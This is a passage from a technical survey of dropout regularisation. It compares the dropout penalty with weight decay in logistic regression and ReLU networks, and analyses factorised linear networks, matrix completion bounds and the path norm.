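For large w, both ½·G(2w) and G(w) approach w/2 and cancel, so the dropout penalty approaches ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.347. The table compares the penalty with its quadratic approximation and with weight decay at α = 0.25, which matches dropout when w is very small.

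| w | Exact dropout penalty | Quadratic approximation | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.141 | 2.000 |
| 8 | 0.346 | 0.011 | 8.000 |

The approximation falls back towards zero because it multiplies w² by π(1−π), which shrinks exponentially as the prediction becomes confident. The exact penalty levels off because half the masks remove the feature, and the loss under those masks is ln 2 however large the weight is.

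As with squared loss, a minimiser's penalty cannot exceed the loss of a model with all its weights at zero, which here is also ln 2. The weight decay penalty at this strength reaches that limit at a weight of about 2.4, but the dropout penalty never reaches it when only one weight is non-zero.

Helmbold and Long prove that, for any dropout rate p, the ceiling is p·ln 2 times the share of examples in which the feature is non-zero, regardless of the feature's size. Rarity alone therefore lowers the penalty on a large weight, whereas in the quadratic approximation the predictions also had to be confident. For a feature that is non-zero in every example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 0.347 to 0.624, while λ goes from 1 to 9.

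### Two features: agreement and disagreement

Suppose the example now has two features, still with p = 0.5. In the first case both contribute w to the score, and in the second one contributes w and the other −w.

| w | Agreeing, exact | Agreeing, quadratic | Opposing, exact | Weight decay, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
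| 2 | 0.164 | 0.071 | 0.663 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.005 | 1.654 | 4.000 |
| 8 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 3.653 | 16.000 |

When the features agree, only the mask that removes both of them leaves a score of 0. That mask has probability ¼, so the ceiling falls to ¼·ln 2 ≈ 0.173. When the features oppose each other, the clean score is 0, but removing either one gives a large score of one sign or the other, and the penalty grows without limit. It grows only in proportion to w, however, while weight decay grows with w². (The quadratic approximation for the opposing case is identical to the weight-decay column, because π stays at 0.5.)

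Helmbold and Long prove the general versions. If every non-zero contribution is positive on every example, scaling up all the weights together leaves the penalty below p·ln 2. If two features contribute with opposite signs on even one example with positive probability, scaling up their weights sends the penalty to infinity, apart from degenerate cases when there are more than two features. Helmbold and Long describe dropout as favouring one very large weight, but two large weights can have an even lower penalty if their features always agree, as the second table shows.

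This is also why the penalty can fall as a weight grows. If the second contribution is fixed at 2 and the first increases from zero, the penalty falls from 0.229 to 0.162 when the first contribution reaches 1, then climbs slowly towards 0.178. The penalty falls at first because the first feature now compensates when a mask removes the second. Under weight decay, any increase in the size of a weight raises the penalty.

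### A non-convex penalty in a convex objective

The dropout penalty is not convex. A convex function's value at the midpoint of a line segment is never higher than the average of its values at the two ends. For an example with feature values 1 and −1, the weights (16, 0) and (0, 16) each have a penalty of about 0.347, but at their midpoint, (8, 8), the features contribute 8 and −8 and the penalty is 3.653. The gap widens as the weights grow, so no convex function can approximate the penalty to within a constant factor.

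The dropout objective is nevertheless convex, because it is an average over masks of logistic losses that are each convex in the weights. The penalty is the dropout objective minus the training loss, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Training with dropout therefore has the effect of a non-convex penalty without the usual risk of a bad local minimum.

Convexity does not guarantee that a minimum exists. Weight decay always gives exactly one minimiser. Helmbold and Long show that, when there are finitely many possible inputs, dropout gives exactly one if and only if every feature sometimes points towards the correct label and sometimes away from it. A word that appears only in positive film reviews fails this test. Raising its weight lowers the loss whenever the word survives the mask and changes nothing otherwise, so the weight can grow as long as training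 continues. If every feature passes the test, a very large weight on any feature would cause very large losses under the masks that drop all the others.

### Data that suit one penalty and not the other

When two regularisers each have their own strength setting, a difference in results might only mean that one setting was too strong. Helmbold and Long therefore fix one dropout rate and one weight-decay strength, then look for two data distributions, one on which dropout has much lower error and another on which weight decay does. Such a pair separates the two regularisers, because a difference in strength alone cannot explain both results.

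Their first distribution favours weight decay. It consists of three equally likely examples, all labelled +1: (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Classifying all three correctly requires two positive weights within about 10 per cent of each other, such as (1, 1). Weight decay with α up to 1/50 produces such weights. Dropout with p of 1/3 or more misclassifies at least a third of the distribution. When a mask removes the first feature, the second is negative on two of the three examples, which pushes its weight down until the third example is misclassified.

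The second distribution favours dropout. All its labels are also +1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/7 |
| −1/1000 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 1/10 | −1 | 1/7 |

Here the first weight must be between 10 and 1,000 times the second to classify every example correctly. Weight decay with α between 1/100 and 1 keeps the first weight too small and misclassifies the last example. Dropout with p up to ½ classifies everything correctly. The first feature almost never points to the wrong label, and when it does its value is tiny, so dropout penalises a large weight on it only slightly. Both results hold for any p from 1/3 to 1/2 and any α from 1/100 to 1/50.

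The contrast also appears with more than two features. In one construction with n features, the first is correct 90 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the other n − 1 is always correct, but only by one vote. Weight decay with α up to 1/(30n) makes no errors. Dropout with p = 0.5 has an error of at least 10 per cent when n is above 125, no better than using the first feature alone. Its masks remove about half the votes at random, and this noise is much larger than a majority of one. Helmbold and Long also built the reverse case, with one small but very accurate feature and many larger ones that are barely better than chance. Dropout can put enough weight on the accurate feature, while weight decay has an error of at least 30 per cent.

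All these results concern the minimisers on the full distribution, so there is no training sample and no generalisation gap. The errors come from the kind of solution each penalty favours, not from overfitting.

### Deep ReLU networks

The comparison with weight decay is even weaker for networks with hidden layers. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analyse ReLU networks with squared loss, mostly with dropout at p = 0.5 on the inputs and all hidden units.

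Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10, with the biases adjusted to match, leaves the network's function unchanged under every mask. The dropout objective and penalty therefore stay the same, while a larger factor can make the weight-decay penalty arbitrarily large. Because the factor can vary continuously, each minimiser of the dropout objective belongs to a continuous family of equally good settings, so none is isolated.

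The same argument applies to the inputs, since the first layer's weights can cancel any change of units. The effect of weight decay, however, depends heavily on the scale of the inputs. Helmbold and Long consider a network with one hidden layer and a data distribution of two equally likely examples, an input of all zeros with target 0 and an input x of length |x| with target 1. The minimiser under weight decay has an expected loss of α²/|x|², up to a maximum of ¼. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.0025 when |x| is 10. When |x| is below 1, every weight is zero and the network outputs ½ for both examples.

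The dropout penalty can grow much faster with depth than the weight decay penalty. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 100 units per hidden layer, d layers of weights and every weight equal to 0.02 outputs 2ᵈ on an input of all ones, because each layer doubles the values it receives. Following Helmbold and Long's calculation, the variance of the output under the dropout masks is (2ᵈ)²·(1.01ᵈ − 1). If the target equals the output, this variance is the whole dropout penalty. It grows from about 52 at d = 5 to about 110,000 at d = 10, while the sum of squared weights only grows from about 16 to 36.

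The penalty's growth comes almost entirely from the size of the output. If the output stayed at 1, the penalty would go from 0.05 to 0.10, roughly in proportion to depth. The exponential growth therefore applies to networks whose outputs also grow exponentially, and not every deep network has a huge dropout penalty.

**Labels.** Let δ be the masked output minus the clean output f(x). Expanding the square gives

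R = average of δ² + 2·(f(x) − y)·(average of δ).

In a linear model δ averages to zero, so the label y disappears from the penalty. In a ReLU network y usually remains. In the paper's smallest example, the input is (1, −1), both hidden units have weights of 1 and no bias, and the output is the sum of the two units. The clean output is 0. Under the masks, δ averages 1 and δ² averages 6, so the penalty is 6 − 2y, which is 6 for a target of 0 and −10 for a target of 8. A negative penalty means that the noisy network fits the example better on average than the full network does.

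In the same example with a target of 8, the penalty is about −2.7 at p = 0.1, −10 at p = 0.5 and +22 at p = 0.8, so the penalty does not always increase with the dropout rate. The penalty can be negative only if some weight, input or bias is negative, because otherwise every ReLU passes its sum through unchanged and the network is linear.

### Two notions of co-adaptation

In 2015 Helmbold and Long supported the view that dropout limits co-adaptation, which they defined precisely. Two weights are co-adapted if keeping both lowers the loss compared with removing both, while keeping only one raises it. In their example, two features are nearly equal and the label depends on which is larger. Weight decay gives weights of about 2.8 and −2.75, with a loss of 0.06. Removing one of them raises the loss to 8 or 15, depending on which is removed, compared with 0.69 when both are removed. Dropout gives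 weights of about 0.035 and 0.014. These are not co-adapted, but they misclassify a point that makes up 32 per cent of the distribution.

The later paper argues the opposite for deep networks, using a different notion of co-adaptation. Its data are two equally likely examples, an input of all zeros with target 0 and an input of all ones with target 1. A network can fit these data without negative weights. Yet with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every minimiser of the dropout objective has at least one negative weight. Helmbold and Long say that this "arguably" counts as co-adaptation, because the negative weights cancel noise that dropout adds to other inputs.

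Their construction puts the K inputs in order and gives each of K hidden units a weight of +1 on its own input and −1 on every earlier one. Under any mask, only the unit for the first surviving input is active, so the layer's total is the same whether one input survives or all of them do. In a very wide network, the objective falls to about 2^(−K)/2. Without negative weights, it is at least 1/(36K), because the average output is a convex function of the number of surviving inputs and so cannot rise from 0 to 1 and then stay flat.

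In training the effect is weaker. In the preprint, Helmbold and Long (2016) trained 1,000 pairs of networks from identical starting weights. The dropout network ended with more negative weights than its partner in 584 pairs and with fewer in 338. The published paper has a smaller experiment with ten starting points and 840 weights in total. Dropout changed the number of negative weights only from 76 to 82, but 70 of the 82 were below −0.1, where there had been none. Weight decay left seven negative weights, all within 0.001 of zero.

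Arora and colleagues disagree, arguing that dropout does prevent co-adaptation because its penalty evens out the contributions of hidden units. The two claims are largely compatible. In the construction above, the hidden layer contains many identical copies of the same block, so no small group of units determines the output. The negative weights make units depend on which *inputs* are present, which is a different property from how evenly the units contribute.

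### How far the L2 analogy holds

The analogy is exact in linear regression and good in logistic regression when individual contributions to the score are small. In both tables, the quadratic approximation is within 16 per cent of the exact penalty up to w = 1. Text classifiers that spread a prediction over many words with small weights fall in this range, which fits Wager and colleagues' finding that the approximation performed much like real dropout.

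Even there, "a kind of L2" is a poor guide to which features will get large weights. Suppose a set of synonyms shares one feature, which is then split into k features, one per word, and only one of them appears in any document. Copying the old weight to all k features leaves the predictions and the dropout penalty unchanged, but multiplies that feature's weight-decay penalty by k. The analogy also gives the wrong growth rate for the dropout penalty once weights are large, and in a ReLU network it can give the wrong sign. In such a network, the size of the weights no longer determines the dropout penalty, since rescaling the layers changes the size of the weights but not the penalty.

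## The exact penalty in factorised models, and why width weakens it

In a network whose hidden units are linear, no nonlinear function is applied between the masks and the output, so the variance identity for squared loss gives the dropout penalty exactly. Such a network can compute only linear maps, but many weight settings compute the same map. These settings have the same ordinary loss but different dropout penalties.

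### The penalty for a two-layer linear network

Suppose a network has r hidden units, and unit i computes vᵢ·x from the input x and passes the result to the outputs through a weight vector uᵢ. If U and V are the matrices with columns uᵢ and vᵢ, the network outputs UVᵀx. Mianjy and colleagues assume that the targets are Mx for some fixed matrix M, and that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. The expected squared error is then the sum of the squared entries of M − UVᵀ, so training amounts to matrix factorisation, which means writing a given matrix as a product of two others.

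With dropout on the hidden units, the output is Σᵢ bᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ, where each bᵢ has mean 1 and variance λ.

1. Output k has variance λ Σᵢ u²ₖᵢ(vᵢ·x)², where uₖᵢ is the weight from unit i to output k.
2. Summing over the outputs gives λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²(vᵢ·x)², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.
3. Averaging over isotropic inputs turns (vᵢ·x)² into ‖vᵢ‖².

The result is

R(U, V) = λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖².

Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization*, derive the same formula for a fixed data matrix, where dropout deletes matching columns of the two factors.

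### Why minimisers are equalised

Let cᵢ = ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, which Arora and colleagues call the flow of unit i. With isotropic inputs, ‖vᵢ‖ is the unit's root-mean-square activation, so cᵢ measures how much the unit contributes to the output. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared flows.

Replacing U by UQ and V by VQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity. The ordinary loss therefore stays the same. The flows do change, but at a minimum of the dropout objective no rotation can lower the sum of their squares, since that would lower the objective. Two inequalities show how small that sum can be.

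The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives r·Σᵢcᵢ² ≥ (Σᵢcᵢ)², with equality only when all the flows are equal. The triangle inequality then bounds the sum of the flows. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, and their sum is its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖\*. The matrix uᵢvᵢᵀ, which is the part of the map that unit i computes, has only one non-zero singular value, cᵢ. Since the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, Σᵢcᵢ ≥ ‖UVᵀ‖\*. Together,

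R(U, V) ≥ (λ/r)·‖UVᵀ‖\*².

Some weight setting always reaches this lower bound. Mianjy and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition of the map, UVᵀ = WΣYᵀ, where W and Y have orthonormal columns and Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. Taking WΣ^½ and YΣ^½ as the new factors makes the squared lengths of their columns equal to the singular values. Multiplying both factors by a suitable rotation Q then evens out these lengths. The unit vector w that points equally along all r coordinate axes satisfies wᵀΣw = (sum of the singular values)/r, so making w the first column of Q gives the first unit an equal share of the total. Repeating the step on the remaining r − 1 dimensions does the same for the other units.

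For example, let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and let the network have two hidden units. The obvious factorisation assigns one unit to each singular value, so the flows are 3 and 1 and the penalty is λ(9 + 1) = 10λ. Using the columns (√3, 1)/√2 and (−√3, 1)/√2 in both factors also produces M, but each unit then has a flow of 2 and the penalty is 8λ, which is (λ/2)·4². Each unit now mixes both principal directions of M.

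The induced penalty is the smallest dropout penalty among all weight settings that compute a given map, and it equals λ/r times the squared nuclear norm of that map. Every global minimiser is equalised, meaning that all its units have the same flow. Mianjy and colleagues liken this to preventing co-adaptation.

The result describes global minima, and gradient descent might stop at a worse local minimum. For an autoencoder with U = V, Mianjy and colleagues prove that every local minimum is also equalised at any dropout rate above zero. They also prove that every local minimum is global if λ is less than rσᵣ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ − rσᵣ), where σ₁ to σᵣ are the r largest singular values of M in descending order. For singular values of 3 and 1 and two hidden units, this requires λ < 1, or a dropout rate below 0.5. Some algebra shows that the condition holds exactly when dropout leaves all r of these singular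 values above zero, so the guarantee does not cover the rates at which dropout lowers the rank.

### How dropout shrinks singular values

Finding the best map now means minimising the squared error plus (λ/r)‖W‖\*² over matrices W of rank at most r. The optimal W has the same principal directions as M, so only its singular values s₁, s₂, … remain to be found. They minimise

Σᵢ(σᵢ − sᵢ)² + (λ/r)·(Σᵢsᵢ)².

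Setting the derivative with respect to a positive sᵢ to zero gives sᵢ = σᵢ − (λ/r)·Σⱼsⱼ. The amount subtracted is the same for every i, so dropout lowers all the surviving singular values by a common threshold τ and sets the others to zero. If ρ singular values survive, adding up their equations gives

τ = λ(σ₁ + … + σ_ρ)/(r + λρ),

where ρ is the largest number for which σ_ρ is still above τ. The table gives the singular values of the solution when those of M are 5, 3 and 1.

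| Width r | Dropout rate 0.5 | Dropout rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.40, 1.40, 0 | 1.25, 0, 0 |
| 30 | 4.73, 2.73, 0.73 | 3.50, 1.50, 0 |
| 300 | 4.97, 2.97, 0.97 | 4.75, 2.75, 0.75 |

Dropout removes one or two of the three principal directions at a width of 3, but none at a width of 300, even with a rate of 0.9.

Mianjy and colleagues checked the theory on a linear network with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, with λ from 0.1 to 1 and results averaged over 50 runs. Training with random masks converged to the predicted minimum of the objective. The variance of the flows across units fell to zero, and faster when λ was larger.

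### Splitting a unit

The factor 1/r comes from splitting a unit into r copies. A single unit with a flow of 1 has a penalty of λ. If r copies replace it, each with its incoming and outgoing weights divided by √r, the network computes the same function. Each copy now has a flow of 1/r, so the total penalty is r·λ/r² = λ/r. The penalty falls because the dropout noise averages out across the copies. At p = 0.5, a single unit that should output 1 outputs 0 or 2, while the total from 100 independently dropped copies is usually within 0.1 of 1.

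Splitting does not lower the minimum weight decay penalty on the two layers. The penalty (α/2)·Σᵢ(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²) is at least α·Σᵢcᵢ, and the flows cᵢ sum to 1 however many copies there are.

| Copies r | Dropout penalty at p = 0.5 | Weight decay with α = 1 | Dropout rate that keeps the dropout penalty at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.990 |

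Cavazza and colleagues use the same idea to show that a fixed dropout rate does not limit the size of a factorisation. Placing two copies of U side by side and dividing by √2, then doing the same with V, leaves the product unchanged and halves the penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so if training could also choose the width, it could always lower the penalty by adding columns. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2018) later called this "pathological oversizing" in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*.

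This is compatible with the finding of Mianjy and colleagues that dropout favours low-rank maps, because they fix the width. At any fixed width, dropout subtracts a threshold from the singular values. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, so in a wide enough network it no longer removes anything.

### A dropout rate that rises with width

The remedy is to make λ grow in proportion to r. Let p₁ be the rate for a single unit and λ₁ = p₁/(1−p₁) the corresponding strength. Solving p/(1−p) = rλ₁ for p gives

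p(r) = rp₁/(1 + (r − 1)p₁),

which is the schedule that Cavazza and colleagues propose, rewritten from their keep probabilities. The factors of r cancel, and the induced penalty is λ₁‖W‖\*² at every width. Cavazza and colleagues prove something slightly weaker, that this is the convex envelope of the induced penalty, which means the largest convex function that never exceeds it. The equalisation theorem of Mianjy and colleagues closes the gap, because it shows that some set of factors always reaches the lower bound.

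Cavazza and colleagues tested the schedule with p₁ = 0.1 on a 100×100 matrix of rank 10 with a little random noise added. Dropout hardly changed the singular values when the rate was fixed at 0.1. With the rising rate, it recovered the rank of 10 and almost exactly matched the solution under the squared nuclear norm. The threshold formula explains both results. The noise has singular values up to about 0.2, and the signal's are near 1. The rising rate gives a threshold of about 0.5, which separates the two, but the fixed rate with 100 columns gives a threshold of about 0.02, which removes almost none of the noise.

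They also factorised 55,000 images of handwritten digits, using factors with 40 columns and keep probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The mean squared error between the product of the trained factors and the closed-form solution was about 0.001, compared with about 0.01 for reconstructing the images.

The schedule requires very high dropout rates in wide networks. The expected number of units that survive a mask is r/(1 + rλ₁), which never exceeds 1/λ₁. Matching the penalty on a single unit at p = 0.5 would leave about one active unit per step, whether the layer has 100 units or 10,000. In the simulation above, a factorisation with 100 columns would need a rate of 0.92 and would keep about eight columns per step. On film ratings, Arora and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and the best rate rose from 0.1 with 30 factors to 0.4 with 190. Both λ and the width therefore increased about sixfold.

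### Deeper linear networks

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extend the analysis to linear networks with any number of hidden layers, all with dropout. The penalty then contains one group of terms for every non-empty set of hidden layers. With two hidden layers there are three groups: a term in λ for the masks on each layer, and a term in λ² for the two sets of masks acting together. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz and triangle inequalities to each group gives the lower bound ν‖M‖\*² for isotropic inputs, where M is now the map that the whole network computes and

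ν = (1 + λ/d₁)(1 + λ/d₂)…(1 + λ/dₖ) − 1

for hidden layers of widths d₁ to dₖ. With p = 0.5 and 100 units per layer, ν is 0.010 for one hidden layer, 0.051 for five and 0.105 for ten. Extra layers therefore make the penalty stronger, and extra units in a layer make it weaker. The factor 1.01ᵈ − 1 in Helmbold and Long's calculation for a ReLU network with equal weights is the same quantity.

Mianjy and Arora prove that ν‖M‖\*² is the convex envelope of the induced penalty at every depth. The two are equal for any map that an equalised network can compute, where equalisation now requires all the terms within each group to be equal. With one hidden layer, an equalised network can compute every map. For deeper networks, Mianjy and Arora prove this for maps of rank one and leave the general case open.

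Their full solution of the dropout objective therefore covers only cases where the best map has rank one, meaning that dropout removes every principal direction but one. When the inputs are isotropic and the targets are an exact linear function of them, this requires the largest singular value of that function's matrix to be at least 1 + 1/ν times the second largest. With five hidden layers of 100 units and p = 0.5, the ratio must be at least 20.6.

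In their experiments, dropout shrank the singular values of deep linear networks and removed the small ones, with stronger effects at higher dropout rates. A squared nuclear norm would reduce all the surviving singular values by the same amount, but these fell by different amounts. This could mean that the trained networks were not equalised, or that training stopped short of the minimum. However, a network with a single output and five hidden layers of five units each became almost equalised early in training and stayed that way.

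### Matrix completion and the weighted trace norm

The results above describe which map dropout selects when the targets are known for every input. Studying generalisation requires data that are partly hidden, and matrix completion is a simple case. Each row of the matrix is a user, each column is a film, and each entry is a rating, but only a small fraction of the ratings are available. The model gives every user and every film r numbers, one for each factor, and predicts user j's rating of film k as Σᵢ UⱼᵢVₖᵢ. Dropout deletes a random set of factors at each training step.

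Arora and colleagues assume that each observed rating comes from user j with probability aⱼ and, independently, from film k with probability bₖ. The variance of one prediction under the masks is λ Σᵢ U²ⱼᵢV²ₖᵢ. Averaged over the ratings, it becomes

λ Σᵢ (Σⱼ aⱼU²ⱼᵢ)(Σₖ bₖV²ₖᵢ).

This is the earlier penalty for a new pair of factors, with row j of U multiplied by √aⱼ and row k of V multiplied by √bₖ. The same argument gives an induced penalty of λ/r times the square of the weighted trace norm, which is the nuclear norm (also called the trace norm) of the matrix with entries √(aⱼbₖ)·Mⱼₖ. If one user submits 100 times as many ratings as another, their row is weighted ten times as heavily. The independence assumption is only roughly true of real ratings, since people choose which films to watch.

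### A generalisation bound for matrix completion

Earlier work on the weighted trace norm had bounded the Rademacher complexity of the class of matrices whose norm is below a given value. Arora and colleagues use this to bound the generalisation gap. Suppose that there are m users, no more films than users, n observed ratings, and that all ratings lie between −1 and 1. (They state a much stronger assumption, that the largest singular value of the rating matrix is at most 1, but the proof uses only the limit on the entries.) Let α be r times the average penalty of the trained factors, without the factor λ. If the factors are equalised, α is the squared weighted trace norm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

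population loss ≤ training loss + 8·√((2αm·ln m + ¼·ln(2/δ))/n),

where the population loss is measured after clipping the predictions to the range from −1 to 1.

The dropout rate affects the guarantee only through α. A minimiser's penalty is at most the mean squared target, which here is the mean squared rating s², so α is at most rs²/λ, up to sampling error. A higher rate tightens the guarantee, and a wider factorisation at the same rate loosens it. If the rate rose with width on the schedule of Cavazza and colleagues, the limit on α would be s²/λ₁ at every width.

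The MovieLens dataset that Arora and colleagues used has 72,000 users, 11,000 films and 10 million ratings. With these numbers, m·ln m/n is about 0.08, the term in δ is negligible, and the bound on the gap is about 3.2·√α. Squared errors cannot exceed 4 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative once √α is above 1.25.

Smaller values of α do not make it useful either. The weighted trace norm is at least as large as the root-mean-square prediction t, because the sum of the singular values is at least the square root of the sum of their squares. The term 3.2·√α is therefore at least 3.2t. The training loss is at least (s − t)², apart from sampling error, because predictions of typical size t cannot match ratings of typical size s any better than that. The right-hand side of the bound is then at least

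(s − t)² + 3.2t = s² + t² + (3.2 − 2s)t,

which is always above s² because s is at most 1. A model that predicts 0 for every rating has a loss of exactly s². At this size of dataset, the theorem cannot show that a dropout-trained model beats predicting zero everywhere. If s were 0.5, it would need more than about 100 million ratings to do so.

The figure of 3.2 is approximate, because the proof sets an unspecified constant in the earlier complexity bound to 1. Arora and colleagues also give a version of the theorem in which the bound falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. That version includes a factor of (ln n)³, which is about 4,200 for 10 million ratings, so its bound is much looser at this size.

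The theorem also needs a condition on sampling, namely that every pair of user and film has

aⱼbₖ ≥ ln m/(n·√(m·number of films)).

Without such a condition, a row that almost never appears in the sample could contain huge entries and add almost nothing to the weighted norm. For MovieLens, the right-hand side is about 4·10⁻¹¹. If all pairs were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 1.3·10⁻⁹, which is 32 times larger. An average film has about 900 ratings, so even if all users were equally active, a film with fewer than about 28 ratings, or 1/32 of the average, would break the condition. Collections of ratings usually contain many such films.

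The bound depends on the right quantity, the weighted trace norm, and implies that the number of ratings per user must grow in proportion to α·ln m. For datasets of this size, however, it is evidence about how the gap scales but not about how large it is.

### Why the architecture matters

These results depend on how the model represents the matrix. If the model stores the matrix M directly, with one weight per entry, and dropout acts on its inputs, Arora and colleagues show that for random Gaussian measurements of M the penalty is λ times the sum of its squared entries. This is ridge regression, which multiplies every singular value by 1/(1+λ) and never sets one to zero. In matrix completion, each observed rating affects only its own weight, so the model learns nothing about the missing ratings.

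Writing the model as a product of matrices does not always help. Take a linear network with any number of hidden layers but only one output, so that it computes w·x for some vector w. A map with one output has a single singular value, and its nuclear norm is just a length. Mianjy and Arora show that such networks can always be equalised. For inputs with second-moment matrix C, the average of xxᵀ, the induced penalty is exactly ν·wᵀCw. The objective is then the average of (y − w·x)² plus ν·wᵀCw. With C computed from the training inputs, setting the derivative to zero gives

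(1 + ν)·XᵀXw = Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. (Arora and colleagues print 1 + ν/n in place of 1 + ν.)

This is ordinary least squares with every weight divided by 1 + ν. With one hidden layer of 100 units and p = 0.5, dropout makes the weights 1 per cent smaller. Their proportions stay the same, so a network that classifies by the sign of its output makes the same predictions. When there are fewer examples than features, many vectors w fit the data equally well, and the penalty is the same for all of them because they give the same outputs on the training inputs. Dropout on the input features does change the relative size of the weights when features are correlated, because it adds λ·diag(XᵀX) to XᵀX.

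The published version of Arora and colleagues' paper draws the broad conclusion from this that dropout gives no useful capacity control in two-layer linear networks unless the inputs satisfy an isotropy condition. The rescaling argument supports this for a single output. With several outputs, however, the induced penalty is λ/r times the squared nuclear norm of MC^½, where M is the map the network computes. This penalty can still remove whole directions from the output, whether or not the inputs are isotropic.

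Dropout does more than rescale in matrix completion, even though each prediction there is also a single number. Matrix completion is a special case of matrix sensing, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix, with weights given by a known matrix A. The factorised prediction is Σᵢ uᵢᵀAvᵢ. Arora and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a convolutional network, which applies the same filter vᵢ to every row of A and combines the results with the weights uᵢ. Dropout removes one filter at a time.

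Weight sharing limits what one unit can do. In the ordinary network with one output, a single hidden unit can compute any w·x, so the other units can be copies of it, and all functions of the same size on the data have the same induced penalty. In matrix sensing, one filter can represent only a rank-one matrix, and a matrix of higher rank needs several different filters. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (√2, 0) both have squared entries that sum to 2, so input dropout on the unfactorised model penalises them equally under Gaussian measurements. With two filters, the first matrix needs a separate filter for each direction and has penalty 2λ, while the second can divide its single direction between two copies and has penalty λ. Dropout on the factors can therefore favour low rank. In ReLU networks, Arora and colleagues find that an ordinary fully connected layer is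 enough to avoid mere rescaling.

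## How the penalty limits capacity in two-layer ReLU networks

In a network with a linear hidden layer and one output, dropout only rescales the solution, because any one hidden unit can compute whatever the whole layer can. A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a hyperplane, so a network usually needs several different units, and two functions of the same size can have different induced penalties. Arora and colleagues study the simplest such network, with one hidden layer and two layers of weights, and bound its generalisation gap. Their only assumption about the weights is that the dropout penalty is small.

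### The penalty and the path norm

Hidden unit j has incoming weights vⱼ and activation aⱼ(x) = max(0, vⱼ·x), and it feeds the outputs through a weight vector uⱼ. Dropout masks the activations, after the ReLU, so the variance identity for squared loss is exact. Summing the variance over the outputs and averaging over the training examples gives

R = λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² âⱼ²,

where âⱼ² is the mean squared activation of unit j on the training set. The labels do not appear, and the penalty is never negative, unlike in the networks with masked inputs that Helmbold and Long analysed.

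Suppose that the inputs are isotropic and also symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally likely. Then vⱼ·x takes positive and negative values of the same sizes equally often, so the ReLU discards exactly half of its mean square. The mean of aⱼ(x)² is ½‖vⱼ‖², and the expected penalty becomes

(λ/2) Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖².

Multiplying out the two squared lengths gives one term for each path from an input through a hidden unit to an output. Each term is the product of the two squared weights on that path. The terms sum to the square of the network's path norm, a measure of capacity that theorists had studied before anyone connected it to dropout.

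For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with equal probability, and two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) and outgoing weights 2 and 1. The first unit has activations 3, 0, 1 and 0, with mean square 2.5, and the second has mean square 4.5. The penalty is λ(4·2.5 + 4.5) = 14.5λ. The squared path norm is (1·2)² + (2·2)² + (3·1)² = 29, so the penalty is λ/2 times the squared path norm.

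Real inputs are rarely symmetric or isotropic, so Arora and colleagues treat the penalty as a data-dependent version of the path norm and do not use the equality in their theorem.

### From a small penalty to a small class of functions

From here on the network has a single output. Let aⱼ be the root-mean-square activation of unit j over the whole data source, and let cⱼ = |uⱼ|aⱼ be the unit's flow. Arora and colleagues consider the class of all networks whose flows sum to at most α:

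F_α = {networks with Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ α}.

In the matrix-completion bound, α corresponds to the square of such a sum. Like the dropout penalty, the flows stay the same when we rescale the weights on either side of a unit without changing the function.

As in linear networks, the penalty is λ times the sum of the *squared* flows, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects it to the plain sum:

Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ √(r · Σⱼ cⱼ²) = √(r·R/λ),

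where r is the number of hidden units. The published inequality omits λ although the penalty includes it, which makes it false in general for dropout rates below one half.

The two sides are again equal only when all the flows are equal. Arora and colleagues say that dropout breaks co-adaptation in the sense that it favours equal flows. In a ReLU network, however, no rotation equalises the flows without changing the function. Dropout still favours equal flows, but the network can move towards them only to the extent that it can split units into copies.

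This tendency does not by itself strengthen the guarantee. Splitting a unit into copies lowers the penalty but leaves the total flow unchanged, so the capacity bound is the same for both networks. At a given penalty, equal flows give the largest possible α. The claims about co-adaptation and capacity are therefore separate, even though both come from the same inequality.

### What value of α dropout leads to

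A minimiser's penalty is at most the mean squared label, which is 1 for ±1 labels. This gives α ≤ √(r/λ), which equals 10 for r = 100 units at p = 0.5. The bound becomes looser as the network gets wider.

A better estimate is available if the network can fit the training data. Suppose that some network of width r fits every label exactly and has equal flows that sum to α₀. Its dropout objective is just its penalty, λα₀²/r. No minimiser can have a larger penalty than that, so for every minimiser

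α ≤ √((r/λ)·(λα₀²/r)) = α₀.

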